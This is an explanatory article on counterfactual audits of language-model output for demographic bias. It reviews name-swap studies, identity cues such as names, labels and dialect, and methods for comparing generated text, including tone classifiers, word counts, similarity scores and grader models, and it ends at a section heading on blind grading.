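# Counterfactual audits of text and reasoning written by language models

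## What is a counterfactual audit, and what changes when the output is text?

A counterfactual audit is a test for unequal treatment. An auditor gives a system two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute and compares the outputs. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability, for which unequal treatment is legally restricted or widely considered wrong. Social scientists have run such tests on human decision makers for at least fifty years, and researchers now run them on large language models. The test is simplest on a scoring task, where the model returns a number, a rank or a fixed choice, such as a rating for a job applicant. It is harder to apply to drafted text, meaning the letters, summaries and advice that a model writes for people to read or use.

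### From résumés to software

The method comes from the correspondence experiment, in which researchers send written applications from invented people and vary the name at the top. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American names. The gap was about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience, and because the names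 were assigned at random, only the name could account for it.

Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that their outcome was crude, because a callback is neither a job nor a wage. They also varied how a name sounds, not a person's race, and some employers may not have noticed. Auditors call the name an identity cue, the part of the input that signals the attribute. The result is also an average. About 88% of advertisements led to equal treatment, mostly because no applicant got a call. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants and 3.5% favoured the African American ones, so the net difference (the rate in one direction minus the rate in the other) was about five percentage points.

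Software is easier to audit than an employer. An auditor can submit the same document under both names, which would look odd to a recruiter. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), a correspondence audit of ChatGPT, lists further advantages: one application does not affect the treatment of the next, and there is no recruiter to detect the experiment. Researchers were auditing software before they audited chatbots. *Fairness Testing* (2017) presented Themis, a tool that generates test inputs for a program and measures how much the program discriminates by characteristics such as race or age. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018) ran 8,640 purpose-built sentences through 219 systems that rate the emotion in a text. More than three quarters of the systems tended to give higher intensity scores to sentences about one gender or one race.

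Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) returned to hiring, this time with language models, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They took 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They asked eight models to summarise the candidate's qualifications in prose and then give scores from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored higher than White ones. The summaries were meant to improve the scores, and the main analysis used only the overall hiring score, so it left open whether the summaries described the eight versions of a candidate alike.

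Scoring audits have produced conflicting results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) lists some that found favouritism towards women and minorities and others that found penalties against minority applicants, although all used the same one-at-a-time design. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews gave pain cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, varying the patient's race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons stayed significant after correction for multiple testing. This null result covers only the scores and decisions the models returned, not what the same models would write about the same patients.

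### The causal definition and the narrower test

The word "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the theory of fair prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every output y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take,

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A the protected attribute, X everything else on record about the person, and U the unobserved background factors that the attribute does not cause. The arrow means setting the attribute to this value and letting everything that depends on it change. For a person with attribute a and record x, each possible output must have the same chance in the actual world as in a world where that person had belonged to the other group.

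An example from Kusner and colleagues shows why the clause about letting other things change matters. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group buy more red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The preference for red cars is X = U + bA, where U is aggressiveness, A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and b is the group's extra liking for red. A premium based on X alone never uses race, yet it overcharges that group. It is not counterfactually fair, because the same driver born into the other group would have had a different X. A premium based on X − bA is fair because it depends only on U.

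An auditor could test both premiums by editing the race on the application form and leaving the car as it is. The unfair premium would not change, so it would pass. The fair one would change by an amount proportional to b, so it would fail. Editing an input tests something narrower than the causal definition, and the two can give opposite results. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) describe their own method, which swaps identity words in a sentence, as "more limited than general counterfactual fairness". *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that counterfactual fairness reduces to the older rule that similar cases deserve similar treatment if the causal links between features are ignored.

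The auditor at least gains a test that anyone can run, because changing "Mr" to "Mrs" in a document is a well-defined operation. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that the causal version requires choosing which alternative worlds to consider and deciding how close they are to the actual one. Nobody can say with confidence how a man's work history, pension or health would have turned out had he been a woman.

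### One care record, scored and then summarised

Suppose a social worker has written a page about Mr Smith, who is 84 and lives alone. An auditor makes a copy that uses "Mrs Smith" and "she" but is otherwise identical. The auditor then gives each version to a model and asks how much support the person needs, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model returns 7 for both. If the two scores also match for several hundred other records, the audit has found no bias on this task.

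Next the auditor asks for a short summary of each copy. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) did this with real records from a London local authority. In one pair of summaries from Google's model Gemma, the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary reads, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both sentences may be true to the record, but a busy manager who reads only the summaries would learn that the man is frail and has no care in place, and that the woman is coping. This could happen even if the model gave both copies the same score, because a score reduces the whole record to one figure, while a summary includes only some of its details.

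An auditor can subtract one numerical score from another, but not one summary from another. Rickman observes that Kusner and colleagues' condition was designed for outputs that are easy to compare, such as insurance premiums. To compare summaries, an auditor has to choose a property to measure, such as the number of words about health, a rating of tone, or a label assigned by a grader model (a second language model that labels the outputs). Each choice reveals some differences and hides others. For example, a count of health terms would detect the missing medical history in Mrs Smith's summary but miss the word "despite".

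Text also varies when the input stays the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Two summaries of the identical record for Mr Smith will seldom match. Scores vary too, but they often repeat exactly. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of its own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) describe ChatGPT answering a request for "ECE" projects sometimes with education projects and sometimes with engineering ones, in proportions that shifted with the user's name. Replacing "5" with "some" in the request removed the difference. A single pair of outputs is therefore weak evidence, and auditors need to know the noise floor, which is how often or how much the output changes when they run the same input again.

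Some differences between outputs are appropriate. A summary of Mrs Smith's record should use "she", and Eloundou and colleagues accept that a chatbot may address users by name or put the name on a form. Content can also differ for good reason. Rickman dropped records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would no longer have described a comparable situation. Garg and colleagues discuss the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a filter for abusive comments should not treat them alike. An auditor can require equal outputs for a loan decision, but for text someone has to decide which differences count, and that is a judgement about values as much as measurement.

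### Two kinds of harm, and some terms

Researchers distinguish representational harm, which is unfairness in how a text portrays a group, from allocational harm, which is unfairness in what people receive. If a model habitually describes disabled men as "unable" and disabled women as coping, the portrayal is unfair even if it doesn't affect anyone's services. If a manager arranges care for Mr Smith before Mrs Smith because of this, the harm to her is also allocational. Audits of drafted text mostly measure portrayal. Showing allocational harm also requires evidence that readers act on the difference. Rickman argues that they do based on research into how the presentation of information affects care workers, not on a test with readers of these summaries.

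Framing is a difference in emphasis, wording, tone or selection when the underlying facts are the same. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two replies to the same request for career advice: "You should take the lead on visible projects" and "You might consider, if appropriate, taking on additional responsibilities". Neither reply is a refusal and the advice is much the same, but the first is far more encouraging.

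An anchor is a figure, an option or a first draft that pulls later judgments towards it. A draft letter asking for a pay rise has to name a sum, and the person editing it will probably settle on a sum close to that one. A cultural default is the set of customs and values built into a draft when the user has stated none. A wedding speech that mentions a white dress and a best man reflects such a default, whether or not it matches the couple's own customs.

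Stated reasoning consists of the reasons a model writes out, either as working before an answer or as a justification for a reader. An auditor can compare it across a pair like any other text. It is also meant to explain the decision it accompanies, but it may leave out the factor that changed that decision.

### The first audits of generated text

Audits of generated text began in 2019, on models that could only continue a sentence. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) wrote ten openings such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ was known for", replaced XYZ with a man, a woman, or a Black, White, gay or straight person, and collected the continuations. OpenAI's GPT-2 continued "The White man worked as" with a police officer, a judge and a prosecutor, and "The Black man worked as" with a pimp. Standard tools for rating sentiment, the positive or negative tone of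 a text, handled such output poorly. Two popular ones rated a sentence about somebody who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore defined regard, a measure of whether a text makes its subject look good or bad, and trained a classifier on a few hundred hand-labelled sentences to detect it.

On that measure, GPT-2's continuations were more negative for Black than for White people and for gay than for straight people. They were more negative for women when the opening was about work, and for men when it was about reputation. An audit that used only one of these two sets of openings would have shown a gender bias in only one direction.

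To account for randomness, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, generated 1,000 continuations for each version of a prompt. They scored the sentiment of each continuation between 0 and 1, then compared the two distributions of scores. For any threshold, they measured the gap between the shares of continuations scoring above it in each version. The average gap over all thresholds is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is 0 when the distributions coincide. The distance was 0.13 between continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we" and those of the same opening about an accountant, with the baker's continuations being more positive. Occupation is not a protected attribute, but Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure on country names and on male and female first names.

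They also saw that a model could get a perfect score of 0 and still be useless, because it could write the same continuation whatever the user wrote. When they trained models to close the sentiment gap, the continuations did become less relevant to the prompt, well before reaching that extreme.

Hand-written openings are also unlike most of what people type. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) instead used 23,679 openings from Wikipedia articles. These prompts were more natural but no longer formed matched pairs, because a sentence about the actor Anthony Tyler Quinn and one about Alice Faye differ in much more than gender. Eloundou and colleagues later got both natural prompts and matched pairs by replaying real ChatGPT requests as though the user had a different name. They could do this only for the first message of a conversation, since a different reply might have led the user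 to write something else next.

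## How is a person's identity signalled, and what else changes with it?

An auditor cannot change a user's race or sex, only the words from which a model could infer it. Those words may be a stated label, a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a stored profile, and in a long document they may run through every paragraph. Whichever cue the auditor picks, other things change with it. A first name, for example, also suggests an age and a social class. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, borrow a term from causal inference and call every such edit a compound treatment, because it bundles the attribute with the particular wording that conveys it. (Whether anything could change a person's race or sex and nothing else is a separate, more philosophical dispute.)

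### Stated labels and stored profiles

The most direct cue is a statement such as "I am a Black man" or "The user is 70 years old". It adds only a few words and leaves little doubt about the group. But people seldom make such statements in practice, for example when asking whether a landlord may keep their deposit. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, suggest that a model may treat such a statement as a request for a tailored answer, even when the attribute is irrelevant to the question.

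Naming the group can also reduce stereotyping in a model's answers. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), models that avoided stereotypes when a question named the group gave more stereotyped answers when the question only hinted at the group through associated characteristics. An audit that uses only explicit labels could therefore miss this stereotyping.

A cue in a stored profile differs from other cues mainly in its placement. Many chatbots keep facts about a user between conversations, and auditors imitate this by adding a line such as "User name is Tyrone" before the request. The placement may matter. Weeber and colleagues put names and labels either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) or in the user's own message, and tested 24 combinations of task and attribute across seven models. Names in the system prompt led to significant differences between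 groups in one of the 24 combinations, and labels in the user's message did so in 20. They attribute part of this gap to position, because the user's message comes later. But they also cite Neumann and colleagues, who found more bias from system prompts, so the effect of position is unsettled.

### Names

Names are more realistic because they appear in accounts, signatures and résumés, and people usually supply them without thinking about it. Their main drawback is that they also suggest many other things about the person.

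*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents assumed that people with typically White or Asian names had more education and higher incomes than people with typically Black names, and they placed Hispanic names lowest. In one of the five surveys, the description included the person's degree. Respondents still put Black names in a lower social class, although the gap was much smaller when the degree came from a private Ivy League university. Audits that use résumés therefore have some protection against names also signalling class, because a résumé states the applicant's schooling, but audits that only attach a name to a chat request have no such protection.

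Choosing more recognisable names makes this worse. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Names like Jalen and Nia are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, so an auditor who wants an unmistakable signal will tend to pick names associated with less education. Gaddis also points out that most Black parents do not choose racially distinctive names, so an audit that uses them represents a minority of Black users. Names can also suggest a person's age, because they go in and out of fashion. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, notes that earlier tests of name lists had not measured this.

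In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola defend using names to signal race. They used an audit with many aliases and detailed public records to test whether people respond to anything in such names other than race. Crabtree and colleagues count this among the work suggesting that signals of class do not influence the subjects of these experiments. That evidence is about human readers. Language models, unlike people, are also sensitive to how a name is split into tokens, the fragments in which they read text, and an uncommon name may be split into several. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examines this splitting as a separate source of unequal treatment, alongside the name's demographic associations.

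### Dialect and earlier conversation

Users also signal their identity by how they write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) argues that audits built on names and other stated facts miss this. Dialect is the clearest example, and a realistic one, because people who write in a dialect use it whatever they are asking about. But changing the dialect means rewriting the request, which also changes its grammar, formality and reading level, and the new text may suggest a region as well as a race.

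Weeber and colleagues consider earlier conversation the cue closest to real use, since every exchange after the first message includes it. Its weakness is that people talk about different things. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed real conversations before questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and $571 at most. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations, and the conversation's topic best predicted the advice.

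The models did not seem to be working out who the user was. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, to guess seven user characteristics from a conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two, gender and English proficiency. Women and men may still get different advice if they bring different topics to a chatbot. Attributing that difference to gender in an audit would misidentify the cause, though the cause may not matter to the users affected.

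### Four cues on the same questions

If all these cues signal the same thing, an audit should reach the same conclusion with any of them. The largest test of that assumption is *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026). They took 501 questions from the collection used in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* and expanded them to 14,440. Users ask whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether something that happened to them is illegal. Race and gender should not affect the right answer to any of them.

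Tonneau and colleagues then added four types of cue for Black and White users:

- first names from three published lists, with 50 names for each combination of race and gender, inserted as a stored profile;
- stated labels in 23 wordings, such as "User is a Black male";
- real earlier conversations from two datasets;
- a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the dialect most associated with Black Americans.

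They gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a frontier model from December 2025.

For each question, they measured a cue's effect by subtracting the model's average answer without the cue from its average answer with it. They then correlated these shifts across questions for each pair of cues. A correlation of 1 means that two cues shift the answers in exactly the same pattern. The shifts from the three name lists correlated almost perfectly (r about 0.99), although the lists had few names in common. The two sets of conversations correlated with each other at about 0.92, and names correlated with stated labels at about 0.84. Correlations with the other cues were lower for conversations, at about 0.7, and only about 0.49 for dialect.

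Responses to Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the same cue signalled their race, while responses to a single group correlated at about 0.66 across different cues. Much of the change in the answers seems to come from the presence of a profile line or a previous conversation, regardless of whom it describes.

A correlation cannot rule out a uniform gap. If every Black user were told to ask for $1,000 less than the matching White user, the two lists would still correlate perfectly. Tonneau and colleagues therefore calculated the ratio of Black to White outcomes for each cue, in each of the nine pairings of a model with a task. The ratios were all close to parity, between 0.92 and 1.08, but in eight of the nine pairings at least two cues pointed in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender. Each cue can show an advantage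 for one group, an advantage for the other, or parity. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

One reason is that the cues differ greatly in strength. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
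|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect (AAVE) | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

When asked, OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. This suggests that the form of the text can change an answer without any inference about the person, although a model's guess when asked does not prove what it infers when giving advice.

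The length and reading level of the prompt also changed with the cue. Questions averaged 42 words without a cue, and 182 or 288 with a conversation in front of them. Conversations raised the reading level by about five school grades, and AAVE lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. Reading level helped to predict the answer in all nine pairings of model and task. Dialect may also have agreed poorly with the other cues partly because of the design, since the AAVE cue involved rewriting the question, while the other cues added text in front of it. The design included no matching White dialect, so AAVE was compared with standard English.

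Tonneau and colleagues allowed only "yes", "no" or a number as an answer, so it is reasonable to infer, but not shown, that their result extends to letters, summaries and advice. Weeber and colleagues included one writing task, in which models wrote about political issues and a grader model rated each text's stance on a five-point scale. Only three of 18 combinations of cue and attribute gave significant differences, among the fewest of any task. But the difference between Black and White users tended to reverse when the cue was a label instead of a conversation. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, likewise found that one-sentence replies from two models differed according to whether users stated their identity or wrote in dialect. Neither experiment measured what a longer draft emphasises or leaves out.

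Weeber and colleagues report much higher agreement between cues than Tonneau and colleagues, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. The results are closer than they look, because Tonneau and colleagues correlated only the shifts that the cues caused. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, and many questions get the same answer under any cue. They also left out dialect, the cue that agreed least with the others.

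### Stating what normally goes unsaid

Many audits insert a group label into a template sentence. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) used three sets of such templates. One set varied the race in neutral job descriptions along the lines of "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". The researchers asked models to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and counted the errors for each racial group. Oddly, many of the models misread White-labelled sentences as negative more often than the average for all groups, much as they did with sentences about African Americans.

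Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed norm, rather than from hostility to White people. American texts often refer to "a Black president" but seldom to "a White president". Filling a template's slot with "White" therefore produces a sentence unlike most of the model's training text, and the model may misjudge it for that reason alone. The pattern also appeared when they prompted the models without any extra training, so the extra training did not cause it. They did not test the markedness explanation directly, and the published version, *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026), still presents it as a hypothesis.

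The distortion could hide bias as well as create a false appearance of it. If the word "White" worsens the result for one version of a sentence, the Black and White versions may get the same result even though the model treats Black people worse than people whose race isn't mentioned. Adding a third version with no label would help reveal this. The problem may also be shrinking. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of false negative readings averaged 21 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and two for the newer Llama-3-8B. Swapping "he" for "she" in a care record largely avoids the distortion, because English pronouns routinely indicate a person's sex.

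### Rewriting a whole document

In a longer text, the cue is rarely a single word. Even swapping pronouns is difficult, because "her" must become "him" in one sentence and "his" in another. The traditional method is to give a program a list of words to delete or replace. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, show how this goes wrong with real online comments. To test a filter for abusive language, they wanted to remove every reference to Islam from comments about it. One commenter had complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim". Deleting the listed words left three pairs of empty quotation marks, so the complaint no longer made sense.

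Replacing words gives more fluent sentences, but it fails where a word has no obvious counterpart. Markedness causes problems here too. Changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" still points to the topic of transgender people, because people hardly ever write "cisgender" unless they are discussing that topic.

Fryer and colleagues instead gave each comment to a version of Google's LaMDA language model with an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". The model produced up to 16 rewrites, and automatic filters discarded those that strayed too far from the original or still seemed to mention the group. Human raters then judged whether the best of the rest were fluent, free of references to the group and still inoffensive, and how close they were in meaning to the original. The model could catch references that a simple list would miss. In a comment about a group called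 Jews for the Preservation of Firearms, it replaced both the name and the initials with those of the National Rifle Association.

For comments about Islam, 84.5% of those edited by word replacement passed all the human checks, compared with 62.3% of the model's rewrites, 33% for deletion and 10.5% for Polyjuice, an earlier text-generating tool. On Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender identity, rewriting and replacement did about equally well, each succeeding roughly a third to a half of the time. The model's rewrites were more varied and took more account of context. Many of its failures were due to the filters, since a lower-ranked rewrite was plausible in 105 of 200 rejected cases. Newer models seem more dependable, at least on a narrow task. A native speaker checked the 546 text components that GPT-5 nano had translated into AAVE for Tonneau and colleagues, and only two needed correcting.

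A fluent rewrite can still be a bad swap if it changes more than the intended trait. In an example Fryer and colleagues use to introduce their method, a comment about Muslim women and headscarves becomes one about Jewish men and yarmulkes. The new comment reads naturally and may be good enough for probing an abuse filter, but an audit of religious bias could not use it because the people's sex has changed along with their religion.

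### Checking a swap

An auditor should use several names for each group. *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (2023) presents ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings vary widely even among names associated with the same race and gender, so a difference between one Emily and one Lakisha may be specific to those two names. With a few dozen names, the auditor can compare the gap between groups with the spread inside each group. But adding names does not remove a trait that a whole list shares. The three lists that agreed at 0.99 would also agree if all of them signalled the same social class, so it helps to choose names that people place in similar classes and age groups.

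An audit also needs several types of cue, preferably ones that real users of the system would supply. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue's result and the range across cues, because a pooled figure would hide any reversals in the direction of the effect. They also advise checking how strongly each cue signals the group to the model. If a model cannot tell that a name is meant to signal a Black person, equal treatment of that name is little evidence of how the model treats people it takes to be Black.

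The hardest thing to check is that nothing else changed. Part of the check is mechanical. Tonneau and colleagues compared all 14,440 questions with their AAVE versions and confirmed that every number was unchanged and that the typical length was the same. For a rewritten document, someone has to read both versions and ask the questions Fryer and colleagues asked, as well as whether any other characteristic of the person described has changed. A neutral cue can show whether the prompt's format is causing the bias. When *ImplicitBBQ* replaced its hints with characteristics that pointed to no group, the open-weight models answered 93% to 100% of questions correctly, so the format was not the cause.

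Yang and colleagues compare the identity edit with a harmless edit of about the same size, such as a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the flip rate, or the share of pairs in which the answer changed, was 14.9%. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question, it was 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would look like a serious gender effect.

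## How can two pieces of generated text be compared?

An exam answer either changes or stays the same, so Yang and colleagues only had to count the changes. To compare two reference letters, auditors usually use tone classifiers, word counts, similarity scores, human ratings or grader models. These tools can give conflicting results for the same texts, in which case whether an audit finds bias depends on the tool used.

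### Tone classifiers

A sentiment classifier turns the tone of a text into a number. Simple ones look words up in a scored dictionary, and others are small language models trained on labelled examples. Toxicity classifiers estimate how likely readers are to find a text abusive, and Sheng and colleagues' regard classifier rates how good or bad a text makes its subject look. All of them need little enough computation to run on millions of texts, so they can detect a shift in tone too slight to notice in a single reply.

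The auditor then must compare two sets of scores. CVS Health's *Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, the guide to an open-source toolkit called LangFair, offers a weak and a strict test. The weak test compares the shares of texts that score above a cut-off, normally 0.5. The strict test measures the distance between the two whole distributions, as Huang and colleagues did. If every letter about a man scored 0.95 and every letter about a woman scored 0.55, the weak test would show no gap and the strict test would show a gap of 0.40.

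Different classifiers can also give opposite results. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, had GPT-2 continue the BOLD openings about women and men, then divided the average score of the texts about women by that of the texts about men. With VADER, a popular sentiment tool, the ratio was 1.03, slightly in women's favour. With a classifier based on DistilBERT, it was 0.94, slightly in men's favour. Toxicity scores for the same kind of text suggested a much larger gap when the continuations were longer. The ratio was 1.07 with ten added tokens and 1.43 with fifty, while the sentiment ratio hardly changed. For GPT-3's continuations of BOLD openings, one toxicity tool gave a ratio of 1.83 and another gave 0.85.

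Lowering GPT-2's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed the direction of the toxicity gap in the ten-token texts. Text length also mattered. When Akyürek and colleagues compared openings about Sikhism with openings about Hinduism, the toxicity ratio was 18 after ten tokens and 3.8 after forty. Part of the instability probably comes from dividing one small number by another. The audited models are old and only continue text, so we can infer little about current chatbots from these particular ratios, but the disagreement between tools is still a good reason to use more than one.

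A classifier also rates the whole text rather than how the text treats the person in it. In one of GPT-2's continuations, a bride is raped. The toxicity tool gave it 0.98 out of 1, although the sentence does not disparage her. The tool may also be biased and score the same sentence differently when its subject is a woman.

In some documents, a more positive tone is no advantage. Rickman quotes two care summaries, one for a man and one for a woman. A sentiment tool would probably rate the woman's summary higher because it describes her as independent, but the man's more negative summary is more useful for someone who needs help at home.

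### Word counts

An auditor who wants to know what a shift in tone consists of can count words. For hedging, the list might include "may", "perhaps" and "seems". A list for agency, meaning how far a text presents someone as acting and deciding, might include "led" and "achieved", and a list for warmth might include "kind" and "caring". A longer text has more room for any of these, so the count has to become a rate:

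rate per 100 words = 100 × (number of listed words in the text) ÷ (total number of words in the text)

A letter with 5 hedges in 200 words is more heavily hedged than one with 6 hedges in 300 words, because it has 2.5 hedges per 100 words rather than 2.0. The rate can also mislead, because it falls if a model adds a paragraph of padding to a letter and keeps every hedge, so it helps to report the counts and lengths too.

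Word lists are easy to check because anyone can look up which words produced a result. But they ignore context, so "She has never led a team" would add to the agency score. "Independent" is praise in a job reference but an argument against providing care in a care summary. A list also misses anything its author did not think of.

Alternatively, an auditor can count every word that appears and test each one for a difference between the groups. With 2,000 different words and the usual 5% threshold, about 100 would appear to differ by chance even if the model treated both groups identically. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.000025 here. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it can hide real differences in uncommon words. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the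 words reported, so an auditor who reports 40 words at the 5% level should expect no more than about two of them to be false alarms.

Grouping words into topics, such as health or family, reduces the number of tests. It also combines rare synonyms such as "frail", "unwell" and "poorly", which may each be too uncommon to show a difference alone. But a topic count cannot distinguish a man's own illness from his wife's, and two summaries can contain the same number of health words while only one mentions the condition that matters.

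### Similarity scores

Similarity scores avoid choosing a property in advance and measure how alike two texts are overall. LangFair has three of them. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words,

ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (m + n)

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. Take two invented summaries of the same care record:

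- Mr Smith is 84, lives alone, has poor mobility and no care package, and enjoys visits from his daughter.
- Mrs Smith is 84, lives alone, has poor mobility, and enjoys visits from her daughter.

LangFair masks identity words before it computes this score, so "Mr" matches "Mrs" and "his" matches "her". All 15 words of Mrs Smith's summary then appear in the same order among the 19 words of Mr Smith's. The score is high, at 30 ÷ 34, or 0.88, even though her summary leaves out the fact most likely to prompt a manager to act, which is that she has no care package.

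Now suppose the model had written, "At 84, Mrs Smith lives by herself, struggles to walk, gets no care package and likes her daughter to visit." This keeps every fact but changes the wording, so only nine words match in order and the score drops to 18 ÷ 39, or 0.46. An auditor who looked for suspicious pairs by their low ROUGE-L scores would flag this harmless paraphrase and miss the omission.

The third score, cosine similarity, copes better with paraphrase. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, u or v, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is

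cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of the list treated as an arrow in space. It is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. But because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, two summaries of one care record are likely to score high even if one of them lacks a decisive detail.

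CVS Health treats values near 1 on all three scores as fairer. Its worked example takes 246 sentence openings that mention race, rewrites each for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, and collects one response to each version. Average cosine similarity between groups was only 0.48 to 0.56, which suggests very different treatment, but the strict sentiment gap was at most 0.012, which suggests almost equal treatment. The example can't show which is right because it doesn't measure how similar two responses to the *same* version would be. In some of its pairs, one response apologizes for not understanding the request while the other simply continues the sentence.

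A similarity score also does not show which group got the better text. A value of 0.5, for example, shows only that the two groups got different text.

### Human raters and grader models

A person reading the two summaries of the Smiths could see at once that the missing care package matters. But human judgements are expensive. At the rates Eloundou and colleagues paid, their 13,000 judgements on about 300 pairs of chatbot replies cost roughly $10,000, including platform fees. Human raters also disagree about what counts as harmful, and auditors often cannot show them private conversations.

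A grader model can answer a question in ordinary language about every pair, at far lower cost. Unlike a word list, it can respond to meaning, and the auditor can ask it about almost anything. But its verdict depends on the wording of the question, the order of the texts and the information it has about the people involved. Eloundou and colleagues encountered all three problems in their study of user names in ChatGPT, the first large audit of a chatbot on real conversations.

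### Replaying a million ChatGPT requests

They started with English-language requests that paying ChatGPT subscribers sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, with personal details removed. A grader model, GPT-4o, proposed categories for a sample of 10,000 requests. After some manual selection, this produced nine domains, such as employment, law and travel, and 66 tasks, such as "write cover letter" and "debug code". GPT-4o then sorted a further 11.4 million requests, about 30% of which belonged to one of the tasks. The final collection held 1.1 million requests, including at most 20,000 per task and a random sample of 100,000 from all chats.

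For the gender comparison, Eloundou and colleagues used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male first names among people born in the United States from 1960 to 2023. For race, they used 320 names, 40 for each combination of four races and two genders. They placed the name in either Memory or Custom Instructions, the two features where ChatGPT stores facts about its users. For each request, they drew two names per group, which gave four pairs of replies to compare. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini.

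They first checked whether some users got worse answers. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's replies to the 100,000 random requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and politeness. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between women and men and by at most 0.15% between races, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But GPT-4o rated one reply at a time, so a list of education projects given to a woman and a list of engineering projects given to a man can both earn a 5.

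### Blind grading
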